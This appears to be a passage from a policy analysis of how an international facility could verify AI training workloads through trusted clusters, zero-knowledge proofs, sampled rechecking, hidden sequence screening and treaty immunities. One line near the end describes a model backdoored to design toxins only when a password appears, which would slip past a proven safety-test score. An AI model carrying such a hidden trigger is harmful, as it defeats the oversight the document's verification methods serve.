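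Harack and colleagues would restrict human assessors much more tightly than the people who read code in patent cases. An assessor would see only the files both sides had agreed on and would send out one bit per judgement, perhaps with a flag visible outside the building. Moderate restrictions might bar assessors from working for a state or a major AI company for several years. For the most sensitive cases, assessors might have to live and work in isolation for years, though Harack and colleagues consider this unworkable in most situations. Assessors could handle the most sensitive files early in their term and less sensitive ones later, so they could still do useful work while their travel was restricted.

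If each of the 58 alarms in the earlier example led to a full 250-hour review, the facility would need about nine full-time reviewers, compared with 150 to read every job. But about 50 honest applicants a year would have to show their files to a person because of a false alarm. A company with unusual code might be flagged repeatedly, and unusual code is more likely to contain something worth stealing.

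Nobody appears to have built a trusted cluster for screening AI workloads. Baker and colleagues list it as infrastructure that still has to be built, and Scher and Thiergart say work on mutually trusted data centres needs to start early. Harack and colleagues think construction could begin immediately, but they say some of the security problems have no publicly known robust solution, and they consider it an open question whether such a centre is feasible.

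A first trial could use one server and invented files instead of hundreds of GPUs and real secrets. Two organisations could put the server in a guarded room, and a team from one could try to smuggle a known password past the other's guards. A separate team could submit both honest jobs and code with planted violations, to measure how many violations the cluster missed and how many honest jobs it refused.

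## Could an applicant prove compliance without revealing the workload?

A trusted cluster protects an applicant's files by guarding the machine that reads them. With a zero-knowledge proof, the reviewer would not need such a machine, because the applicant would send only a mathematical proof that some statement about the files is true. A zero-knowledge proof must let an honest applicant prove any true statement of the agreed kind, give a dishonest applicant almost no chance of getting a false one accepted, and reveal nothing to the reviewer except that the statement is true.

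The biotechnology firm might use such a proof to show that it trained its protein model on the files it registered, for exactly 5,000 steps, without sending the reviewer any of the protein data, though nobody has done this for a job of that size.

### A warhead in front of a neutron beam

In 2014, Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a physical version of the idea for nuclear warheads. An inspector has good reason to believe one warhead is real and wants to know whether a second object is the same. The inspector could find out by sending neutrons through each object onto a bank of detectors, but the counts would also form a picture of the design.

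The owner therefore secretly loads the detectors beforehand with the negative of that picture. If a real warhead should let 300 neutrons through to one detector, the owner preloads that detector with 700 counts, and preloads one that should receive 450 neutrons with 550. After the exposure every detector reads about 1,000, and the inspector sees a blank picture. If a fake lets 400 neutrons through to the first detector, that detector reads 1,100.

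The owner could still cheat by preloading the detectors to suit the fake. To prevent this, the owner must prepare two supposedly identical sets of detectors, and the inspector randomly assigns one to each object. Half the time, a set made for the fake ends up behind the real warhead, and the result is no longer blank. The chance of cheating undetected through ten rounds is 1 in 1,024. The physicists later tested the principle on small metal cubes. The method shows only that two objects match, so the inspector needs some other reason to trust the reference object.

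### A training run as a chain of small claims

To make its training provable, the firm would first publish hashes of its data, code and starting weights, which would commit it to those files without revealing them. It would hash each batch of data, then combine the hashes in pairs to form a tree, hashing each pair until one hash remained. With 5,000 batches, the firm would need only 13 more hashes to show that a particular batch belongs to the tree.

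The firm would also record a hash of the weights after every step. It then has to prove the same claim 5,000 times:

weights after step t = update(weights before step t, batch t)

The finished model came from the declared run if every claim holds, the first weights match the public model, and the last weights match those the firm takes from the facility.

Most of the work in a step is multiplying large tables of numbers, and there is a shortcut for checking that. Suppose the firm says that A × B = C, where each table has 8,192 rows and columns. Repeating the calculation takes about 550 billion multiplications. A checker can instead pick a random column of numbers, r, and test whether

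A × (B × r) = C × r

which takes about 200 million. A wrong C passes only if the random numbers happen to cancel the error. In the system that Liao, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe in *zkLoRA*, random numbers have about 2^254 possible values, so this practically never happens. A zero-knowledge proof makes similar random checks on numbers the reviewer cannot see, and masks the few values that the checks would expose. For operations that are not simple arithmetic, the prover shows that each input and output appear together in a public table of correct answers.

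These checks need exact whole numbers, but GPUs round their results. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) therefore replaces the model with an integer version, whose first choice for the next token matches the original's 86.3% of the time. A company that uses its model to answer customers' questions could offer them the integer version, but the biotechnology firm would have to train in integers or also prove that the rounding was done correctly.

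### Two months to prove half a day's training

The oldest results are discouraging. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that Kaizen, a 2024 system, needed 882 seconds to prove one training step of an image model with 10 million parameters. For training with a formal privacy guarantee, *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (Ge, Qu and colleagues, 2026) puts the slowdown from proving at more than 1,000 times for models of about that size.

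Newer systems handle much larger models, mostly by proving a smaller computation. Liao and colleagues prove a step of LoRA fine-tuning, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original weights unchanged. Liang and colleagues prove only the finished model's test score. Solberg and FlashProve, a system from Anthropic, both prove that a model produced a particular text, and FlashProve also hides the weights.

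| System | What it proves | Model size | Proving time | Size of proof |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Liao and colleagues | One fine-tuning step on one sample | 13 billion parameters | 249 seconds, plus 554 to commit to the numbers | 233 MB of commitments |
| Liang and colleagues | A test score on 512 tokens | 1.1–1.5 billion | 41–59 seconds, added up from separate measurements | 17–20 MB |
| Solberg | One run on 4,096 tokens, without zero knowledge | 32 billion | 92.5 seconds | About 140 MB |
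| FlashProve, as Solberg describes it | One run on 1,024 tokens | 400 billion, of which each token uses 16 billion | About 9 seconds, in batches | 19 MB |

*Seal, Then Sample* (2026) reports proofs of selected parts of a run on a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, which is the size of the firm's model, though the results come from a single execution.

Solberg's result works out at about 0.7 trillionths of a second per parameter per token. At that rate, one pass over the firm's data would take a single GPU:

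(70 × 10^9) × (20 × 10^9) × (0.7 × 10^−12) ≈ 9.8 × 10^8 seconds

Proving the model's predictions alone would take 31 years on one GPU. Working out the adjustments to its weights takes about twice as much arithmetic as the predictions, so proving both would take 93 years, or about 66 days on 512 GPUs. The training itself takes half a day on the same 512 GPUs. At $3 per GPU-hour, the proof would cost about $2.4 million and the training $17,500.

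This estimate is optimistic, since nobody has proved a full training run of a large language model at anything like that speed. Baker and colleagues reported an estimate that proofs would multiply the cost of training by about 500,000, whereas the figures above imply a factor of about 140. Hiding the weights is probably not the main source of that cost, because FlashProve hides them at a similar speed per parameter in use. Ansari still counts proof of training among the least mature of the tools a treaty would need most.

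The prover has to read the real files, so it matters where the firm computes the proof. Doing so on its own premises, with the 16 H100s that the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would allow it, would take almost six years. The firm would therefore have to use the facility's machines and rely on confidential computing to hide the files from the operator. A flaw in the chips could then leak the data, but it could not make a false proof pass. This is an advantage over attestation, which someone with a stolen key can forge.

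### Recording everything and checking a little

The firm could save most of the computing time by proving only a random sample of steps. If the reviewer picked 50 of the 5,000, the proofs would take about 16 hours on 512 GPUs. As with rerunning segments, this would almost certainly catch widespread cheating, but if only five steps were false, the chance of catching any of them would be about 5%.

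In June 2026, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang proposed a full system of this kind in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*. The developer would record hashes throughout the training run, and a network tap would provide an independent record so that the developer could not fabricate a run. They estimate that recording would add 2–10% to the cost of training a model with 405 billion parameters, mostly because the GPUs would have to do arithmetic in a fixed order. This estimate excludes computing the proofs. They expect a working prototype to take about 36 months and list 13 problems to solve first.

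Anyone who checks a workload by sampling has to decide how much cheating to tolerate. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) gives figures for a system that checks parts of a chatbot's answers. At the default setting of 315 samples, a company could skip just under half of the computation every time and still pass. Reducing that share to a tenth would require 2,073 samples and about 6.6 times as much proving.

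Recording the run and checking parts of it afterwards is a compromise that takes less computation than a proof. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes AFTune, a system for customers who pay a cloud company to fine-tune a model they are not allowed to see. AFTune divides the run into blocks, each covering a few layers of the model over a few training steps. Training runs on ordinary GPUs while the system stores the values at each block's boundaries and sends their hashes to the customer. Afterwards the customer picks some blocks, and a trusted execution environment in an ordinary processor recomputes each one, compares the results with the record and reports only whether they agree.

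Recording added 11–28% to the training time of a 14-billion-parameter model and 18–36% for one with 8 billion. Rechecking a block took between 21 seconds and about two minutes, plus up to 40 seconds of preparation. The odds of catching a cheat depend heavily on the kind of cheating:

| Cheating | Blocks checked | Chance of detection |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Skipping a quarter of the steps | 5%, at random | 87% |
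| Replacing a tenth of the training samples | 20%, at random | 36% |
| Replacing a tenth of the training samples | 10% of the blocks where data enter | 98% |
| Altering a tenth of the weights in one step | 50%, at random | 50–75% |

The reviewer of the protein model cares most about the data and should concentrate on the blocks where the data enter. Even so, 10,000 toxin sequences of 200 tokens each would fill only half of one 4-million-token step. If a firm hid them all in a single step, a 10% sample would probably miss them, although training on them once might not teach the model much.

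Storage could be a bigger obstacle than time. A typical 70-billion-parameter model has 80 layers and passes 8,192 numbers per token from each layer to the next. If the firm kept these numbers and the matching gradients at every fourth layer, it would store about 690 kilobytes per token, or 14 petabytes for the whole run. KAUST's GPU partition has 20 petabytes of working storage, shared by all its users. AFTune can store less and recompute what is missing, but the recomputed numbers must match the originals exactly, which makes running on ordinary GPUs less convenient.

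The firm would reveal much less than in a full-code review, since each check opens one small part of the run inside protected hardware and no person reads it. But Jin and colleagues assume that the hardware is secure, and the DDRop and TEE.fail attacks suggest that a host state could read the opened blocks or forge the results. Running the checks on a jointly guarded cluster would reduce that risk.

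Recording a run without protected hardware takes even less computing time, but shows the reviewer more. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), committing to a run of a 7-billion-parameter model took 5.8 milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds for an older zero-knowledge proof. Each check then reveals a few of the model's actual weights to the reviewer.

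### Screening DNA orders without reading them

Companies that make DNA to order already use hidden matching to look for dangerous sequences. A customer's order may be a trade secret, and a list of the most dangerous sequences would be useful to a terrorist. SecureDNA, a free screening system run by a Swiss foundation, compares the order with the list while keeping both hidden. In 2024, its developers reported results from screening 67 million base pairs of DNA from companies in the United States, Europe and China.

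The DNA company's software cuts an order into overlapping windows of 30 bases and turns each into a number, x. The comparison then works roughly like this:

1. The software raises x to a secret random power r and sends x^r to a group of key servers. The arithmetic is of a kind where nobody knows a practical way to get from x^r back to x.
2. The key servers, each of which holds only part of a secret key k, together return x^(rk).
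3. The software removes r, which leaves x^k, and sends that to the database.
4. The database holds h^k for every hazardous sequence h and reports any match.

Ordinary hashes would not be enough, because anyone could hash known viruses and look for matches, just as they could with public datasets. In this scheme, testing a guess requires the key servers, which can limit the number of queries. The people who compile the list still have to know what is on it.

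The same method could test the firm's proteins. With windows of 20 amino acids, a protein of 200 amino acids has 181 windows, so 100 million proteins of that length have about 18 billion. If a processor core manages 20,000 of these operations a second, each stage would take about 250 core-hours, a trivial amount compared with the training. The firm and the reviewer would both learn whether there was a match, but neither would see the other's sequences.

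An applicant might well submit clean data for matching and then train on something else, whereas a DNA company has little reason to screen one order and make another. The facility would need to verify that the matched data corresponds to the hashes of the training files, and that the training used those files. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) describes proofs for the second check. They keep the samples hidden and fail if the developer swaps in a sample that is not on the approved list.

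Exact matching is also easy to evade. If the firm changed every twentieth amino acid in a toxin, no window of 20 would match the original, yet the protein would still be 95% identical to it and might still be poisonous. SecureDNA deals with this partly by adding variants that are likely to still work to its list. But a window of 20 has 380 variants with one change and more than 68,000 with two, so nobody can list them all.

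AI makes such disguises easier. In 2025, a team led by Microsoft researchers used protein-design tools to produce tens of thousands of altered versions of 72 dangerous proteins. Many got past the screening software that DNA companies used. After updates, the software caught about 97% of those most likely to work. But it could read the sequences and look for resemblances, which is much harder when the sequences are hidden. Text would be even harder to screen, because someone can rewrite laboratory instructions so that no phrase matches the original.

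### Computing on encrypted data

In principle, the facility could do far more than match hidden sequences. With fully homomorphic encryption, a computer works on encrypted numbers and produces an encrypted answer, so the operator never sees the data. With secure multi-party computation, several computers each hold a share of the data that is meaningless on its own, and they compute the answer together. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) reports that researchers have applied both methods to language models, with significant overhead.

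Common estimates of the slowdown from homomorphic encryption range from thousands of times to a million times. At 10,000 times, the firm's half-day of training would take 13 years. The reviewer also learns nothing until somebody decrypts the verdict, and the firm should not be the only one with the key. Both techniques are realistic for a small check with a short answer, but not for training the protein model.

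### Nobody has written a test for "harmless"

Even free and instant proofs would only cover statements that someone can write as an exact test. The firm could prove that it used 8.4 × 10^21 FLOP, that it started from the public model or that no window of its data matched the list. It could also prove that it followed a procedure. For example, Ge and colleagues check that a developer added the random noise that protects individuals in the training data, which takes 4.4–14.9% extra time. But like attestation, such a proof does not show that the program does what people wanted. Allen and colleagues also draw this distinction.

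A proof about the declared run also doesn't cover any other run, so the reviewer would still need the operator's records for the other nine and a half days.

The nearest thing to a proof that a model is safe is a proof of its score on a safety test. In Liang and colleagues' scheme, the developer commits to the finished weights, the auditor then chooses the questions, and the developer proves the score without revealing the model. Because the weights are fixed first, the developer cannot train for the test. But the developer sees the questions, so the reviewer would have to write new ones for each model, and experts would have to agree on which questions reveal a dangerous skill. Liang and colleagues warn that their certificate "should not be read as a broader guarantee" of safety. For example, a firm could prove a low score for a model that designs toxins only when the request contains a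 password.

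## Can law keep the host state away from the files?

However a facility checks a workload, the training has to run on machines in some state's territory, and that state can send in its police. The state can promise by treaty not to. International organisations have had such promises for decades, and the states founding a shared facility would probably make it an international organisation to get this protection.

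### Premises, archives and staff

Under the International Atomic Energy Agency's 1957 agreement with Austria, published in IAEA's *The Texts of the Agency's Agreements with the Republic of Austria* (1959), "the headquarters seat shall be inviolable". Austrian officials may not enter on duty without the Director General's consent, and nobody may seize private property there without that consent. The Agency's archives are "inviolable wherever located". The Agency may use codes, and its official communications are immune from interception. Its staff have immunity from legal process for anything they say, write or do "in their official capacity", and they keep that immunity after they leave the Agency.

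CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, has similar rights under the Swiss Federal Council's *Accord entre le Conseil Fédéral Suisse et l'Organisation Européenne pour la Recherche* (1955). Swiss officials need the Director-General's express consent to enter CERN. Its archives are inviolable, as are all documents it owns or holds. A later protocol for CERN's member states, reprinted in the Dutch government's gazette as *Protocol inzake de voorrechten en immuniteiten van de Europese Organisatie* (Officiële bekendmakingen, 2004), protects all documents "in whatever form held by the Organization or belonging to it".

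If Austria wants to take a precaution for its own security that affects the agreement, it must agree the measures with the Agency. Switzerland may take any useful precaution for its own security, but must then contact CERN as quickly as circumstances allow to agree how to protect CERN's interests. An applicant who feared the host state would much prefer the Austrian wording.

### Do a user's encrypted files count as archives?

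These agreements date from when an organisation's archives were mostly its own papers. The protein data would belong to the biotechnology firm, and the facility might be unable to read them.

The wording of the IAEA agreement favours the firm, because it defines archives to include records and documents "belonging to or held by the IAEA". An organisation therefore need not own a file for it to count as part of its archives. It can also hold a file it cannot read, just as it can hold a sealed envelope. However, the definition lists things like correspondence, films and sound recordings, and a court might doubt that a customer's training data are the same sort of thing.

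The nearest court ruling also defines archives broadly. In July 2016, Slovenian police investigating staff of the country's central bank seized the governor's emails and electronic documents, some of which concerned the work of the European Central Bank (ECB). The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Case C-316/19 Commission v Slovenia* (2020) held that documents connected with the ECB's tasks were part of its archives even when a national bank held them. As Zieliński (2025) notes, this includes documents that the national banks wrote themselves. A facility's task would be to run other people's workloads, so the same reasoning could cover the protein data. But the national banks are part of the same system as the ECB, while the firm would be only a customer of the facility.

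No court seems to have decided whether a customer's encrypted files count as part of an international organisation's archives. They probably do if the organisation runs the machines itself. This is less certain if a national company runs them under contract, because the company may be the one holding the files. The founding treaty could settle the question by defining archives to include everything applicants upload.

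Under that sentence, the organisation could hand over the firm's data without asking the firm, because an organisation can waive the protection of its own archives. To prevent this, the treaty would need to require the applicant's consent, or at least give the applicant time to object. Protection can also end when files leave the organisation. In a 1987 case about the International Tin Council, Britain's highest court held that documents were no longer protected once the council's officers had passed them, with authority, to outsiders. If a reviewer sent some of the firm's proteins to an outside specialist, that copy might lose its protection.

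### Servers with the status of an embassy

Estonia has obtained treaty protection for a whole data centre in Luxembourg. The host state treats such a centre, called a data embassy, much like diplomatic premises. Estonia's backs up ten state datasets, including court files and the land and business registers, according to e-Estonia (2020). A lawyer quoted in Microsoft's *Diplomatic immunity for data* explains that Estonia did not want to be the first to test in court whether the ordinary rules for embassies cover a server.

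The Chambre des Députés' *Projet de loi portant approbation du „Agreement between the Grand Duchy* (2017), the bill by which Luxembourg's parliament approved the agreement with Estonia, contains the full terms. Luxembourg's officials may not enter the premises without Estonia's approval, except in a fire or similar emergency. Everything Estonia stores there counts as its archives and is exempt from search and seizure, and its equipment is immune from legal process. Estonia may encrypt its official communications as it likes. Three arbitrators settle disputes. Either side can end the agreement by giving 24 months' notice, and Luxembourg must then hand over the data and equipment only to Estonia's representative.

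The notice period would suit a facility because an applicant with a ten-day job would have time to finish it and leave. But the agreement protects only a state's data. According to the bill, the centre is also not legally an embassy, and no individual gets immunity.

Monaco opened its own data embassy in Luxembourg in July 2021, according to luxembourg.public.lu's *E-embassies in Luxembourg*. Gulf schemes are more relevant to companies. A 2018 Bahraini law lets foreign customers, including private firms, keep data in designated centres under their home courts' jurisdiction. The law applies to cloud computing in general, which presumably includes AI work.

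Saudi Arabia published a draft Global AI Hub Law in April 2025. Pinsent Masons' *Saudi Arabia offers data sovereignty to foreign countries with ‘AI hub’ law* describes three kinds of hub. A foreign government could have a "private hub" with immunities for its staff, premises and data. An "extended hub" would let a foreign operator host data under another country's law, with that country's backing. A "virtual hub" would be the easiest for a private firm to use. A Saudi provider would host the firm's data or applications, and the firm's home courts would have exclusive jurisdiction over them.

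Saudi authorities could still "take action" if they reasonably considered that hosting or processing the content might harm the kingdom or another state. A model suspected of designing toxins would easily meet that test. The government could also end an arrangement on national security grounds, after which the law's protections would last only 120 days unless the notice gave longer. CMS's *Shaping the future of data sovereignty* (2025) lists no immunities for virtual hubs and notes that the home state's courts could issue binding orders about the data, which Saudi authorities would help enforce. The scheme therefore would not protect a firm from its own government. According to CMS's *AI laws and regulation in Kingdom of Saudi Arabia*, the draft has not become law.

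The World Economic Forum's *AI Infrastructure in the Age of Sovereignty* (2026) gives the most explicit treatment of AI workloads. It sets out a framework for "digital embassies" that would host computing as well as storage. It recommends letting guests use end-to-end encryption with no intermediary holding the keys, strictly defining when the host may ask for access, and logging every request. A facility could copy these rules.

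The framework is advisory and meant to support bilateral agreements, although participants in the discussion that launched it spoke of a "Vienna Convention for digital embassies", according to Digital Watch's *Digital Embassies for Sovereign AI*. The World Economic Forum also describes the newer schemes as extending home-country protection to computing on "non-sensitive data", but the firm's laboratory data are sensitive.

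An agreement between two states does little to restrain a third. Mando Rachovitsa's paper, featured in Legal Theory Blog's *Rachovitsa on the Data Embassy Model* (2026), examines what duties other states have towards Estonia's centre under diplomatic law and the law of war. Those duties may give little protection in a conflict. Internet Policy Review's *Data embassies* reports that drone strikes hit Amazon's data centres in West Asia in March 2026. It also argues that data embassies give less independence than governments claim, because they run on American chips and cloud software.

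### Orders to people outside the building

A state that cannot enter the premises can send its order to the facility's staff or suppliers. The American CLOUD Act of 2018 requires companies that provide communications, storage or remote computing to hand over data in their "possession, custody, or control" when they receive a valid order, even if the data are stored outside the United States. The company must be subject to the jurisdiction of American courts, and the government normally needs a judge's warrant to obtain the contents of a customer's files.

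China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 is much vaguer. Article 7 requires organisations and citizens to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work, and to keep what they know about it secret. The law provides no clear way to contest a request in court. The Chinese government denies that the law requires companies to break other countries' laws, and lawyers disagree about how far it applies abroad.

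| Who receives the order | CLOUD Act | National Intelligence Law |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The facility's staff | Aimed at service providers, not individual employees | On its wording, any Chinese citizen |
| Contractors | Those that store or process data as a service and are subject to US jurisdiction | Chinese companies, and probably foreign ones operating in China |
| Cloud suppliers | The main target, including for servers abroad | Chinese suppliers |
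| Chipmakers | Little to hand over, since they do not hold the files | Chinese chipmakers, which could face a request for technical help |

A chipmaker's signing keys would be more useful to a government than any files the chipmaker holds. US law is unsettled on whether the government can force a company to weaken its own product. In 2016, a judge ordered Apple to write software that would help the FBI unlock a dead attacker's iPhone. Apple refused, and the government dropped the case after finding another way into the phone, so no higher court ruled on the question.

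The facility's immunities would help only against states that had accepted them, so an agreement with the host would not bind the United States or China. The United States can protect an international organisation's property and archives under a 1945 law, but the president has to designate the organisation and can later revoke the designation. A treaty would do little to protect a reviewer from pressure if their family lives in a country whose government wants the files. It would be more useful for the facility to avoid suppliers that hold readable data, because a company that has only encrypted copies and no key cannot hand over readable ones, even under a legal order.

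### Trade agreements and source code

Some trade agreements directly restrict government demands for source code. The agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada that took effect in 2020 bars a government from demanding source code, or algorithms expressed in it, from another member's companies as a condition for importing, selling or using their software. The older Trans-Pacific agreement (CPTPP) has a narrower ban, which covers only mass-market software and excludes software for critical infrastructure.

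These clauses would protect the firm's code for turning proteins into tokens if a host state demanded it as a condition of importing the software. They probably wouldn't cover the training data or the trained weights, which are not source code in the ordinary sense.

The exceptions are also wide. The North American agreement lets regulators and courts require code for a specific investigation or inspection, with safeguards against disclosure, so a police warrant would be allowed. Both agreements also let states act to protect their essential security. Governments have become less keen on clauses that protect source code. The United States withdrew its support for one in talks at the World Trade Organization in October 2023, partly to leave room for regulating technology companies. The text that most of the negotiating countries settled on in 2024 omits it.

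The founders of a facility would also have to check whether these clauses prohibit a full-code review, since such a review is itself a demand for source code. The exception for inspections would probably cover it, but an express exemption in the founding treaty would be safer.

### Police at the gate

Suppose a local court suspects the biotechnology firm of designing toxins and issues a warrant for the protein data. The host state's police arrive on the fourth day of the firm's run. The facility's agreement with the host state copies the International Atomic Energy Agency's.

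The guards can lawfully refuse to let the police in. The warrant has no effect inside without the Director General's consent. This holds even if the firm's files are not archives, because the agreement also forbids seizing private property on the premises. The disks belong to the facility, so they are immune from search too.

The Director General might still decide to help, because the IAEA agreement obliges the organisation to cooperate with the authorities so that they can properly enforce the law, and a suspicion about toxins should be addressed. The Director General can set conditions, so the facility could let one specialist examine the data on the premises and take nothing away. If the Director General refuses, the host can ask for arbitration. Each side chooses an arbitrator, and those two choose a third. If they can't agree within six months, either side can ask the President of the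 International Court of Justice to appoint one, but by then the ten-day job would be long over.

Neither the firm's employees nor the contractor who maintains the servers has immunity, so the police could question them in a hotel across the road.

If the police force their way in, the host has violated the agreement, but no tribunal can send officers to recover the disks. In Slovenia's case, the Court of Justice of the European Union did not rule until December 2020, almost four and a half years after the seizure. Slovenia had neither returned the protected documents nor let the ECB identify them by the European Commission's deadline. It argued that it had kept them confidential, but the court did not accept this as an excuse. The Commission could not say exactly which protected documents the police had taken, so the court inferred from the quantity seized that some must have been protected.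 Slovenia belongs to a union whose courts can fine it, whereas a host outside such a system would mainly fear that applicants would leave and other states would retaliate.

Encryption makes seizing the servers less useful to the police. The disks contain only encrypted files, and the readable key is held only on the firm's computer in its home country and in the servers' protected memory. If the police unplug the servers, the copy in memory is lost. They would have a better chance of reading the files if they kept the servers running and attacked the chips, which costs little for someone with physical access.

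The facility could wipe the keys from memory as soon as an alarm sounded. If the job saves its state every five hours, wiping the keys would lose at most five hours of training on 512 GPUs, or about $7,700 at $3 per GPU-hour. The encrypted saves would remain on the disks, so the facility would not have destroyed the evidence, and a court could still ask the firm to decrypt them.

The host might then demand the key. British law, for example, lets authorities require a person to disclose an encryption key or decrypt the data. Refusing carries up to two years in prison, or up to five in national security cases. The firm should therefore keep its key in another country, with employees who do not travel to the host. The firm's own government could still compel those employees to hand it over.

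### When the thief has immunity

The rules that keep the police away from the firm's files would also keep them away from a thief on the staff. Suppose a senior reviewer copies the finished weights onto a pocket-sized drive. On paper, immunity should not protect the reviewer, because stealing is not part of the job. CERN's 2004 protocol, as Officiële bekendmakingen reprints it, gives staff immunity only for acts they do in their functions and "within the limits of their duties".

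The police cannot search the reviewer's office without consent. Under the IAEA agreement, the authorities may not seize officials' baggage or inspect official baggage. Officials at the senior grade of P-5 or above have the privileges of diplomats of comparable rank, which generally include immunity from criminal prosecution even for private acts. The authorities may not inspect these officials' personal baggage either, so a reviewer of that grade could carry the drive through the airport.

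The Director General must waive an official's immunity if the immunity would impede justice and waiving it would not harm the organisation. An organisation embarrassed by the case could cite the second condition to refuse. A waiver also takes time, so a reviewer working for a foreign government could go home before it was granted.

Estonia's agreement avoids this problem by giving nobody personal immunity. A facility probably couldn't go that far, because the host could then arrest a reviewer to make them talk. It could give all its staff immunity for official acts only, with no diplomatic privileges for senior reviewers, and let an outside panel decide within days whether to waive it. It could also search everyone on the way out, since immunity protects staff from the host's police but not from their employer.

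The firm would have to claim money from the facility, not the host state, because Austria and Switzerland both disclaim international responsibility for what the organisations on their soil do. International organisations are immune from ordinary lawsuits, but the 2004 protocol requires CERN to put an arbitration clause in most of its written contracts and to provide a way of settling claims for damage. CERN's immunity does not protect it from enforcement of the resulting arbitration award. CERN lists a separate arbitration procedure for non-disclosure agreements.

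Even with a right to arbitration, the firm would have to prove how the weights got out and what they were worth. Commercial cloud contracts often limit the provider's liability to roughly what the customer has paid. For this job that would be about $370,000, probably much less than the cost of the laboratory work that produced the data. An applicant could ask for a fixed sum per breach, backed by insurance or a fund from the member states, so that it would at least not have to prove the value of a secret.

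The firm could also sue a rival that used the stolen model. Members of the World Trade Organization have to protect trade secrets, and a court can order a company to stop using one and delete its copies. But nobody can confirm that every copy has been deleted, and the order has little force in a country whose government wanted the model stolen. The firm might have to bring a new case in every country where the weights were found.
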